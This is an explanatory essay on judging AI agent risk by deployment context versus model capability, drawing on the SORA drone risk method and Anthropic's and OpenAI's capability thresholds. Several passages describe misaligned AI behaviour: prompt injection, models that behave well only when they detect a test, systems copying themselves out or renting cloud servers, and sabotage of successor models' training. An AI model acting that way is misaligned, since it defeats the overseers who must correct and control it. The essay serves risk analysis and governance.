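# Assessing AI agent risk by deployment context rather than model capability

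## What is being compared

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move data between systems. People mostly judge an agent's risk in one of two ways. They test what the underlying model can do, or they look at the agent's particular job: what it can access, who would be harmed if it went wrong, and what would stop it. The two methods can produce very different risk assessments for the same model.

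Suppose a company licenses one language model and gives it two jobs. In the first, it summarizes each report in a folder for an employee, on a machine with no network connection. In the second, it works in the finance department, where it edits the code that charges customers and deploys the changes to the live payment system. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, are identical in both jobs.

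The summariser and the payment agent use the same model, but nearly everything around it differs. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Permissions determine what the tools may do. The summariser can read one folder and write to another, while the payment agent can alter a production database. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T its tools, E the environment in which they run and P the agent's authority and privileges. Only M is the same in both jobs. The paper attributes the danger largely to P, when an agent has more authority than its task needs and untrusted input can influence how it uses that authority. Deployment context is a broader term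 that covers an agent's tools, permissions, data, users, oversight and surroundings in a given use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. An invented example shows why both matter. If the model makes a serious mistake in one task out of a thousand, and each agent does 200 tasks a week, each agent makes a serious mistake about every five weeks. The summariser's mistake is a misleading page, which its reader may or may not catch, while the payment agent's mistake could charge ten thousand customers twice before anybody notices.

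In practice the likelihood would change too. The payment agent works through longer tasks, and some of what it reads may come from strangers, who can hide instructions in a message for the agent to follow (prompt injection). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator for organisations that deploy agents, includes almost the same two jobs, executing financial transactions and summarising internal meetings. It lists sensitive data, write access and irreversible actions among the factors that raise severity, and autonomy and task complexity among those that raise likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists because it gives an agent more to damage and an attacker a way in.

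Jobs like making payments seem to be growing more common. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

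### Who can answer which question

Model-centric assessment estimates risk from tests of the model itself, regardless of how people later use it. The tests measure what the model could do if a skilled person tried to get the most out of it. The developer is best placed to run them, and can do so before release, with full access to the model and its safety filters switched off. Several developers have written safety policies around such tests. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it must have stronger safeguards. The approach is attractive because one round of testing is relevant to every later use, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

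Operation-centric assessment estimates how likely one defined use is to hurt someone, and how badly, given the system, its setting, the people exposed and the safeguards. Aviation authorities assess many drone flights this way, using a method called SORA. For the payment agent, only the company deploying it can make this assessment, because only the company knows which passwords the agent holds, how fast the finance team could reverse a bad change, and whether the engineer who approves changes actually reads them. However, the company usually lacks knowledge of the model. IMDA tells organisations that buy an agent from a supplier to consider how far this limits their visibility and control.

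Neither model capability nor deployment context has a clear boundary. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) at the testing group Apollo Research point out that a model's abilities depend partly on what surrounds it. A model that cannot mount a cyberattack unaided may be able to when its standing instructions include the manual for attack software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and calls the single model a poor target for regulation, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. It also criticizes rules aimed at uses, which it says can cost more than rules aimed at models and deter adopters.

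The boundary of an operation is also hard to draw because nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) contrasts agents with technologies such as automated vehicles, which regulators can test and certify for one activity before use. An agent is general-purpose, and it chooses how to reach the goal its user sets. A drone operator can file a route, but when the company tells its agent to fix failed payments, it does not know which files the agent will open or which commands it will run. An assessment of that job therefore has to set bounds on what the agent could do.

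### Ability, tendency, setting and safeguards

Arguments about agents often conflate four things: what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its setting allows, and what could prevent an action from causing harm.

On ability, Sharkey and colleagues offer the most careful vocabulary. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. Written as sets:

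contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Their example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so it can reach the answer by finding an online calculator. Cutting the summariser off from the network reduces its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. For the payment agent, the reachable capabilities are the difficult ones. If the code it edits happens to contain a password for the customer database, the agent can reach customers' records even though nobody granted it that access. A list of permissions describes only contextual capabilities, so a company that relies on the list alone will understate the risk.

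A model's propensity to do something is separate from its ability to do it. Many chatbots decline to write abusive text that they are able to write, as users show whenever they trick one into doing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that passing a test of a task reveals little about when a system would try that task in use, how often it would succeed, or whether its setting would let any harm follow. Propensity is also harder to test than ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Stein says that the model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action. This is probably a little too simple, since an agent's instructions also change how it behaves, but it explains why a flaw that is harmless in the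 summariser can lose money in the payment agent.

Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI system's setting that matter most to the risk of it escaping human control altogether: the criticality of the systems it interacts with, its access to channels such as the internet or cloud computing, and its permissions to take particular actions. An agent that can rent cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. In their account, loss of control requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and an enabling environment together, so removing any one of them would prevent it.

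Safeguards are the remaining factor. Containment keeps a system inside its approved physical or digital area. A mitigation is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a spending limit, a backup or a human sign-off. Residual risk is the risk left after mitigations. Sharkey and colleagues reasonably count guardrails among the things that determine a system's affordances, but guardrails and affordances can fail in different ways. If the summariser's machine has no network hardware, nobody has to stay alert to keep it offline, whereas the engineer who approves payment changes has to spot every bad one. IMDA warns that people who constantly supervise agents grow tired of alerts and come to trust the machine too much.

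Lorica (2026) concludes in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that tight restrictions can make a strong model safer than a weaker one that is allowed to change many systems. This is hard to dispute for harms that require write access. The main positions differ on how many of the harms worth worrying about require it.

### The main positions

Takayuki Osogami (2025) of IBM Research argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* for regulating agents by how long they may act without a human. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible catastrophe. Regulators often estimate a model's danger from its training compute, the amount of calculation used to make it. Osogami accepts that this predicts the risks of most existing language models fairly well, because they share an architecture. But agents gain much of their ability from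 searching and planning while they run, and that computation is hard to count because agents can split it between them, store the results for later or learn from them. The state of the world is also hard to monitor, since nobody can observe all of it or say beforehand which state leads to catastrophe. Actions are easier to monitor because designers specify them and an agent can record its own.

Under the proposed rule, regulators may treat sequences of T actions as acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that has not finished after T steps must consult a human. Developers or deployers would submit the agent's permitted actions, its limit T and the evidence for shorter sequences. The rule limits the number of steps because designers can remove an action that is dangerous by itself, but they cannot check every combination. An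 agent with ten possible actions has a thousand sequences of three steps and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct measure of risk, and has no solution for agents that collaborate without anyone planning it. The rule does not fit neatly into either kind of assessment. It sets separate limits for each type of agent, as an operation-centric method would, but it requires a sequence to be acceptable from any normal starting point, which deliberately leaves out most of the context.

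In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look to deployment and institutions for much of AI safety. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, but argue that people can control whether capable systems acquire power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving each system only the privileges its task needs, making it default to a safe state when it fails, keeping its actions reversible, and auditing it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model itself because "whether a capability is harmful depends on context", which the model often lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from phishing, but an email filter, a browser warning or a trained employee can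 still stop the attack, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The two also argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable in lesser ones. Their case depends heavily on that last premise, but Bengio and colleagues describe how competition can work against it by pushing deployers to cut back on safeguards that take money or time.

Supporters of capability testing point to harms that a model can cause with almost no permissions. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then even the summariser, which can only write text for a person to read, could give that help to a user who wants it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help of this sort. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the way to stop a bioweapon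 is to screen people who try to buy the materials. Supporters of testing can reply that a developer can act before release, while screening has to work everywhere afterwards.

Deployment contexts also change. A company can quickly widen an agent's permissions. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) or someone steals them, other people can run or alter the model without the limits that the first deployer set. Sharkey and colleagues observe that very capable systems are more likely to be targets for theft and more likely to be able to copy themselves out, so the chance that containment fails may rise with capability. This is in slight tension with their diagram, which shows capability and affordances as independent axes. They recommend more auditing as either capability or affordances grow, and an audit of any decision that expands what a system can reach.

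## How drone flights are scored for risk

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation authorities and regional safety organisations, published the first edition of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) in 2017. Edition 2.5 (JARUS, 2024) has ten steps, starting with a description of the planned flight and ending with a file of evidence that the aviation authority accepts or sends back.

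### Why drones got their own method

Authorities normally approve an aircraft by examining its design and certifying the type, with further rules for manufacture, training and operation. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2022), a review by a panel of the United Nations' aviation agency, this system was unsuitable and too burdensome for drones. Drone technology was also developing faster than regulation, and existing rules differed between countries. JARUS wanted a single procedure that any country could use.

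JARUS divides drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights have very low risk, and "certified" flights are risky enough to need formal regulation like that for crewed aircraft. SORA is for the "specific" category, which covers the flights in between. An operator can skip the assessment if its authority has already published a standard scenario that fits the flight. Australia, for example, has one for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight in remote airspace below 400 feet.

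The level of safety that JARUS aims for is the same in all three categories. It chose the figures so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does:

- On the ground, fewer than one death per million flight hours.
- In mostly uncontrolled airspace, where pilots keep clear of each other by looking out, fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours.
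- In mostly controlled airspace, where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, one mid-air collision per billion flight hours.

A drone that flew for eight hours every day would take more than 340 years to reach a million hours, so a small operator cannot prove from its own record that it meets the ground target. SORA instead assesses the risk indirectly. The operator estimates how much harm an out-of-control drone could do in a given place, and then has to show that loss of control will be rare enough for that level of harm.

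### The space around a flight

In step 1 the operator documents the aircraft, the crew, the procedures and the places where it wants to fly. Most of the later scores depend on where the operator draws the boundaries of those places on its maps.

Suppose a surveying company wants to photograph roofs in a suburb. Its drone measures 1 m between the blade tips and has a top speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h). The pilot will keep it in sight and no higher than 80 m, in uncontrolled airspace well away from any airport. The space where the drone will normally fly is called the flight geography. The company adds a contingency volume around it, which in this example extends 20 m higher. If the drone strays into the contingency volume, something has gone wrong and the crew must bring it back. Together, the two spaces make up the operational volume, and the company must plan to keep the drone inside it.

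A drone that breaks out of the operational volume should come down in the ground risk buffer, a strip of land around that volume. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone is high, so the company needs a 100 m buffer. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and a drone could crash there if it flew away. Its outer edge is three minutes' flight at top speed from the operational volume, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The company's drone covers 4.5 km in three minutes, so the minimum applies and the company has to consider the population out to 5 km.

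JARUS also distinguishes between an operation that is in control and one where control has been lost. An operation is in control as long as the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger, even if a motor is malfunctioning or the drone has strayed. Loss of control of the operation begins when the contingency procedures cannot deal with the problem, or when the outcome "highly relies on providence". A crash counts as loss of control, and so does an unplanned emergency termination of the flight, even inside the operational volume. The term refers here to a drone operation, not to humanity losing control of AI.

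### Danger to people below

Step 2 produces the intrinsic ground risk class, a score from 1 to 10 for the danger to people on the ground before any safeguards count. The operator needs the drone's largest dimension, its top speed, and the highest population density anywhere in the operational volume and buffer. It then looks up the class. The columns for the three smallest sizes of drone are:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
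|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The surveyors' drone is in class 1 over a controlled ground area, where the only people present are those taking part in the operation. The same drone is in class 5 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per km² and class 7 over a packed stadium, solely because of the people underneath. Each tenfold rise in population density adds one class.

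SORA still scores the drone by what it can do in one respect. An operator has to enter the designer's stated top speed for the drone, even for a flight at walking pace, because JARUS reasons that a slower mission may not shrink the area of impact. The score also depends on the most densely populated spot on the company's map. If the buffer overlaps a crowded open-air market with more than 50,000 people per km², the whole flight moves from class 5 to class 7.

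The table does not include weight. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a set of slides from the EU's aviation safety agency on the draft of edition 2.5, explains that an impact becomes lethal at around 80 joules. Above that, the drone's size matters most, because a larger drone has a larger critical area, the area of ground where a crash would probably kill a person. However, a drone that weighs 250 g or less and has a top speed of at most 25 m/s is in class 1 wherever it flies.

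Because the table has fixed columns, a drone that grew from 3 m to 3.1 m could move up a class under the previous edition. Edition 2.5 lets an operator calculate its drone's critical area and choose the matching column. EASA gives the example of the Penguin C, a fixed-wing drone with a 3.3 m wingspan. Its calculated critical area is about 120 m², less than JARUS assumes for a 3 m drone, so its operator may use the 3 m column.

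This flexibility makes the score depend more on the model used to calculate it. EASA later published separate instructions for the calculation in its *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024). One commenter warned EASA that the method might not be conservative, because the critical area depends on what counts as a loss of control. Edition 2.5 counts human error as a loss of control, even when a pilot flies a working drone into the ground.

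### Credit for safeguards, and proof that they work

In step 3, which is optional, the operator can lower the ground risk class with mitigations. How much each one earns depends on its robustness:

| Ground mitigation | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings shelter people | −1 | −2 | No option |
| Limits on where or when the drone flies | No credit | −1 | −2 |
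| Crew watch the ground and avoid people | −1 | No option | No option |
| A gentler or smaller impact, for example with a parachute | No credit | −1 | −2 |

Robustness has two parts. Integrity is how much a safeguard reduces risk, and assurance is how certain anyone can be that it does. JARUS grades both as low, medium or high and takes the worse of the two:

robustness = min(integrity, assurance)

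For low assurance, the operator only has to declare that the safeguard is good enough, although the authority may ask for evidence. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, usually from tests or past flights. For high assurance, a competent third party, which may be the authority itself, has to verify the safeguard.

Suppose the surveyors buy an excellent parachute. If they only declare that it works, its robustness is low and it earns no points. The same parachute earns one point with good test data and two with independent verification. This rule is demanding, since a safeguard can be better than anyone has proved, but it gives operators a reason to pay for tests. It also prevents them from making up for weak evidence by promising a bigger effect. A parachute that hardly slows the drone has low robustness too, even if an independent laboratory has tested it thoroughly.

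One point should correspond to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, but an operator earns it when a mitigation moves the population at risk into the next band down, which can take less than a tenfold cut. EASA illustrates this with a fictional delivery route that crosses an area of 3,000 people per km². The draft had a band boundary at 2,500, so rerouting to lower the density to 2,450 earned a full point for an 18% reduction. The final edition has different bands, but an operator just above a boundary can still earn a point with a small reduction.

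The surveyors claim a one-point reduction for shelter, which lowers the ground risk class from 5 to a final value of 4. JARUS allows this reduction for drones that are unlikely to break through the roof or walls of an ordinary house, provided that they do not fly over large open-air crowds. Shelter and other measures that reduce the number of people at risk cannot lower the score below the value for a controlled ground area. If the final class is above 7, the flight is too risky for SORA, and the operator may have to seek certification instead.

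### Danger to other aircraft

Steps 4 to 6 cover collisions with crewed aircraft. The air risk class runs from class a, where encounters are very unlikely, to class d, where they are frequent. The operator determines the class from the type of airspace, the altitude, and whether there is an airport or a city nearby. The operator doesn't need to count crewed traffic at this point, so the class is a general rating for that type of airspace and may be wrong for a particular street.

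The surveyors' flight starts in air risk class c. *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (Habibi, Rao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard classes, in which a flight below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace is class c over an urban area and class b over a rural one. In step 5 the company can lower the class through strategic mitigations, which it arranges before take-off, such as flying when there is less traffic. Keeping the drone in sight lowers the class by one, though never to class a, so the surveyors' residual air risk class is b.

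Step 6 addresses the remaining collision risk through tactical mitigations, which work during the flight. Because the pilot can see the drone, JARUS accepts watching for other aircraft as sufficient in every class. The company has to document how the pilot will spot other aircraft and when to move out of their way. If the drone flew out of the pilot's sight, the company would need another way to detect and avoid aircraft, with low robustness in class b, medium in c and high in d. In class b, a low-flying drone could avoid aircraft mostly by dropping quickly to a height where no crewed aircraft flies.

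### From two scores to one grade

In step 7 the operator combines the ground and air scores into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. A higher SAIL means that the operation must stay under control more reliably. JARUS presents this as a grid, but the entire grid follows from converting each score to a grade and taking the higher one:

| Grade | Final ground risk class | Residual air risk class |
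|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | |
| VI | 7 | d |

SAIL = max(ground grade, air grade)

The surveyors' operation scores III for ground risk and II for air risk, so it is SAIL III, the higher of the two. Without mitigations, both scores would have been IV. Claiming shelter lowered the ground score and keeping the drone in sight lowered the air score, but either measure alone would have left the operation at SAIL IV. Averaging the scores would have given a lower result for either measure alone. Taking the maximum makes sense here because a single event, loss of control, can lead to both kinds of accident, and it has to be rare enough for the worse one.

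The grades correspond to assumed failure rates. JARUS explains its ground risk model in a technical annex, Annex F, and *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a technical document about drones that fly away, states the resulting relationship:

rate of loss of control per flight hour = 10^(−SAIL)

At SAIL II an operation should lose control less than once in 100 flight hours, and at SAIL III less than once in 1,000. The surveyors can use these rates to check whether they meet the ground target of no more than one death per million flight hours. If they lose control once per 1,000 hours, they meet the target as long as no more than one loss of control in 1,000 kills somebody. At SAIL VI the assumed rate is one loss of control per million hours, so the operation would meet the target even if every loss of control killed one person.

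But nobody measures these rates before approving a flight. JARUS says that the SAIL "is not quantitative" and that it determines how well the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, which JARUS describes as the collected experience of many experts. A company with better training and maintenance plausibly loses control of its drones less often, but that one more grade makes this ten times rarer is an assumption.

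### Keeping the drone in its area

Step 8 sets the requirements for containment, which protects people in the adjacent area from a drone that flies away. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* lists what has to happen, in order, before a drone reaches them: the crew loses control, the drone does not crash within the operational volume or buffer, the containment measures fail, and the drone flies out past the buffer.

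The operator works out the average population density of the adjacent area and checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 km of the operational volume. The operator uses the average, rather than the maximum as in step 2, because a drone that has flown away could go in any direction. With no such crowd nearby, the surveyors need only low containment.

Containment requirements become stricter as the SAIL falls, because a lower SAIL permits more frequent losses of control. If the surveyors add a tested parachute, their ground risk class falls to 3 and their operation to SAIL II. With a stadium of 60,000 spectators within 1 km, they would then need medium containment, whereas low containment would have been enough at SAIL III. Lowering the SAIL can therefore reduce a company's work on general reliability but add some work on containment. Stronger containment also requires a more careful calculation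 of the buffer. If the buffer turns out larger than before, the company has to return to step 2 and score the ground again.

Operators could try to exploit these boundaries. JARUS warns authorities to watch for applicants who extend the operational volume over land they don't intend to use, just to change the make-up of the adjacent area. Any score that depends on boundaries the applicant draws probably needs a similar check.

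### Seventeen objectives

In step 9 the SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives. These cover the competence of the operator, the drone's design and maintenance, its radio link, procedures, crew training, recovery from human error, and weather. Counting the requirements at each grade shows how quickly the burden grows:

| SAIL | Assumed loss of control, less than once in | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
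|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 hours | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 100 hours | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1,000 hours | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 10,000 hours | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| V | 100,000 hours | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| VI | 1,000,000 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

At SAIL III, the surveyors can generally meet six objectives by declaring that they comply. Nine more, including those for maintenance and crew training, need evidence. Only the operating procedures need high robustness, which means a third party must verify them. The company does not have to address the remaining objective, which is to show that the drone's essential components meet an airworthiness design standard.

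The operator is responsible for all 17 safety objectives, but six of them depend entirely on the drone's designer. These six concern how the aircraft was built, whether it protects itself from pilot error, and whether it can cope with bad weather. At SAIL I and II, the operator generally does not have to prove any of the six, although SAIL II has extra guidance for designs with novel or complex features and little flying experience. From SAIL III upwards, the operator needs information that only the designer has, and JARUS lets the designer decide whether to share it. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* provides a partial remedy by allowing the regulator to grant a drone configuration a "SAIL Mark" certificate, which operators can rely on when they describe the aircraft's technical features.

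Step 10 is the comprehensive safety portfolio, which combines the flight description, the scores, the requirements and the evidence for each. JARUS recommends that operators talk to the authority much earlier. Steps 1 to 9 establish what the operator will have to prove, so they can agree on the SAIL with the authority before anyone spends money on tests. If the final evidence is insufficient, the operator can add safeguards, change the drone or choose a less risky flight.

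### What SORA leaves out

The scores cover only deaths among uninvolved people, on the ground or in crewed aircraft. JARUS excludes privacy, financial loss, environmental damage and slow-acting harm such as toxic emissions. The scores also exclude people who take part in the operation, since they should know the risk and consent to it. Drones that carry passengers are out of scope. Dangerous cargo, such as explosives or hazardous medical samples, needs separate approval.

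The score no longer covers damage to critical infrastructure. ICAO lists such damage among the harms in edition 2.0, alongside deaths on the ground and in the air. In edition 2.5, JARUS leaves it to a separate assessment because countries view it differently and it is hard to quantify. JARUS prefers to measure deaths because they are easy to define and hardly ever go unreported. That makes the score more consistent, but it can also make a flight look safer than it is. If the surveyors flew their drone over a substation in empty countryside, the ground risk class would be 2, the same as over a bare field, even though a crash could cut off power to a town.

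Fleets are another gap, because a score for one drone does not show whether fifty drones with the same faulty software would fail at the same time. For drones that fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, JARUS recommends separately assessing common-mode failures, where a single cause disables many aircraft together. It leaves the operator and the authority to adapt the method. The UK CAA does not let operators rely on its version of SORA alone to fly multiple drones at once, and tells them to get in touch before they apply. Collisions between two drones are also out of scope for now, and JARUS expects companies flying many drones to have their own plan for keeping them apart.

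JARUS also leaves deliberate interference out of the main procedure and covers cybersecurity in a supplement that adds requirements to the safeguards and objectives. The ground and air risk scores have no input for how attractive a target the drone is or how capable an attacker might be.

### Reviews and experience

ICAO's panel reviewed edition 2.0 in October 2022 and judged it favourably, with conditions. The strengths it listed included the method's detail, wide adoption, international consensus and underlying quantitative modelling. The panel found the method fairly straightforward for people who already know it, and useful for the purpose JARUS designed it for. It also noted that the method relies heavily on qualitative inputs, takes time to understand, and works only for drones. The panel cautioned operators against treating it as a checklist.

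The ICAO panel says that SORA is not a universal method for assessing risk and that JARUS intended it only for uncrewed aircraft. The theory behind it could apply to other new kinds of aviation, but only after significant changes. AI agents differ from drones much more than other aircraft do, so the warning applies more strongly to anyone who wants to borrow SORA's numbers as well as its structure.

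Edition 2.5 addresses the complaint about qualitative inputs for ground risk by replacing labels such as "sparsely populated" with population densities. Little has changed for air risk. According to EASA's slides, the two annexes on air risk stayed the same "due to lack of time", and JARUS still listed the annex on the theory of the air risk model as in preparation when it released the new edition. The final grade therefore gives equal weight to a fairly numerical estimate of ground risk and a rougher estimate of air risk.

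Habibi and colleagues, a robotics group at the University of Luxembourg, applied under edition 2.0 and got permission to fly research drones on their campus. Their experience shows how strongly the setting can affect the score. They planned to fly no higher than 30 m, with a 30 m tether fixed to a heavy weight and barricades to keep people out. The intrinsic ground risk class was only 2, but the initial air risk class was d because the campus is in controlled airspace near an airport. Class d by itself leads to SAIL VI, the highest grade. The group had to argue from local facts, including that crewed aircraft could not fly below 150 m there. They describe the process as slow, repetitive and hard to interpret without expert knowledge, and suggest that software could do many of the steps.

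In its guide for applicants, *Specific operations risk assessment*, the Australian authority CASA lists the faults it commonly finds. Operators miscalculate the risk classes, fail to describe the operation properly, or claim mitigations and objectives without enough evidence. The robustness rule exists to catch the last of these faults, but it only works if someone at the authority reads the evidence.

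There is less evidence on whether the underlying rates are right. The UK CAA says it is working with JARUS to supply newer accident data and validate the assumptions behind the safety targets. For now, it assumes that any application that follows the method meets those targets. In *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted*, the trade outlet Unmanned Airspace reports on a white paper by an association of professional drone operators in the Netherlands. If the association is right, the containment rules may be stricter than necessary for professional crews. But its members would benefit from looser rules, so the accident data the regulators are gathering should carry more weight.

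### Adoption in the EU and the UK

In the EU, edition 2.5 is now the standard way to assess flights in the specific category. EASA, which had used edition 2.0 since October 2019, adopted it through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). The agency told national authorities and industry that the EU version made few changes, mainly to fit European law. The safety targets and the ten steps in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) are the same as in the JARUS text. The EU version adds security, liability, insurance and data protection to the list of exclusions.

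Approvals under the older edition will last for some time. Norway also follows EASA's text, which was published on 29 September 2025 according to *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), Civil Aviation Authority Norway's notice to operators about the change. The authority kept accepting new applications under edition 2.0 until 31 March 2026. Because its permits run for two years and follow the rules in force at the time of the decision, some Norwegian operators may still be flying under the old edition in 2028.

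The UK has its own version, which the UK CAA adapted from edition 2.5 and scheduled for amendment on 1 October 2026. It uses the same ground risk table but assesses air risk differently. In EASA's slides, a flight below 150 m over the countryside starts in air risk class b. The UK text that preceded the October amendment started flights at any height in ordinary uncontrolled airspace in class c, because crewed aircraft may fly low there without warning or radio contact. For the surveyors' drone over farmland with fewer than 50 people per km², the ground grade is II. On the JARUS grid, class b leaves the flight at SAIL II, while class c raises it to SAIL IV, which implies a hundredfold lower rate of loss of control. The operator could lower the UK score, for instance by keeping the drone in sight.

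JARUS says that future revisions will cover collisions between two drones, and between ordinary drones and drones that carry people. A future edition should also include the missing annex on the theory of air risk and guidance for the authorities that judge applications.

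## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

A drone operator carries out the SORA assessment and relies on the designer mainly for facts about the aircraft. In AI, the company that builds the model does most of the published risk assessment, usually before it knows what customers will use the model for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, each follow a written policy. The policy names a kind of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes how capable a model would have to be to contribute to one. The company tests its models for that ability, and a model that reaches the capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. Both policies are voluntary, and the companies deal with legal thresholds in separate documents.

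### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It sets thresholds for four threats:

| Threat | What would cross the threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, vetted exemptions and security against theft |
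| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A heavily relied-on system with extensive access to sensitive assets and enough skill to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' capabilities and tendencies, and on its own monitoring |
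| Automated research and development (R&D) | Models that could replace Anthropic's researchers, or that double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical AI development, examine the models' alignment systematically and pursue much stronger security |

Anthropic calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, only if people rely on it heavily and give it access to things worth sabotaging. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in Anthropic's research department and below it in the summariser's folder.

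Crossing a threshold used to have a more definite consequence at Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the same day, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. For example, if it has a model that crosses the R&D threshold and no competitor is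 close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

A capability threshold now mostly requires Anthropic to make an argument about risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which must estimate the residual risk from each threat. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, then tell the board. An aviation authority can refuse a drone flight, but Anthropic's policy gives no outside body that power over its models.

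### From a cyber test to a decision

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's does, and in August 2026 the company had to apply it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A capability must meet five criteria to qualify as risk-relevant, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

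OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, High.

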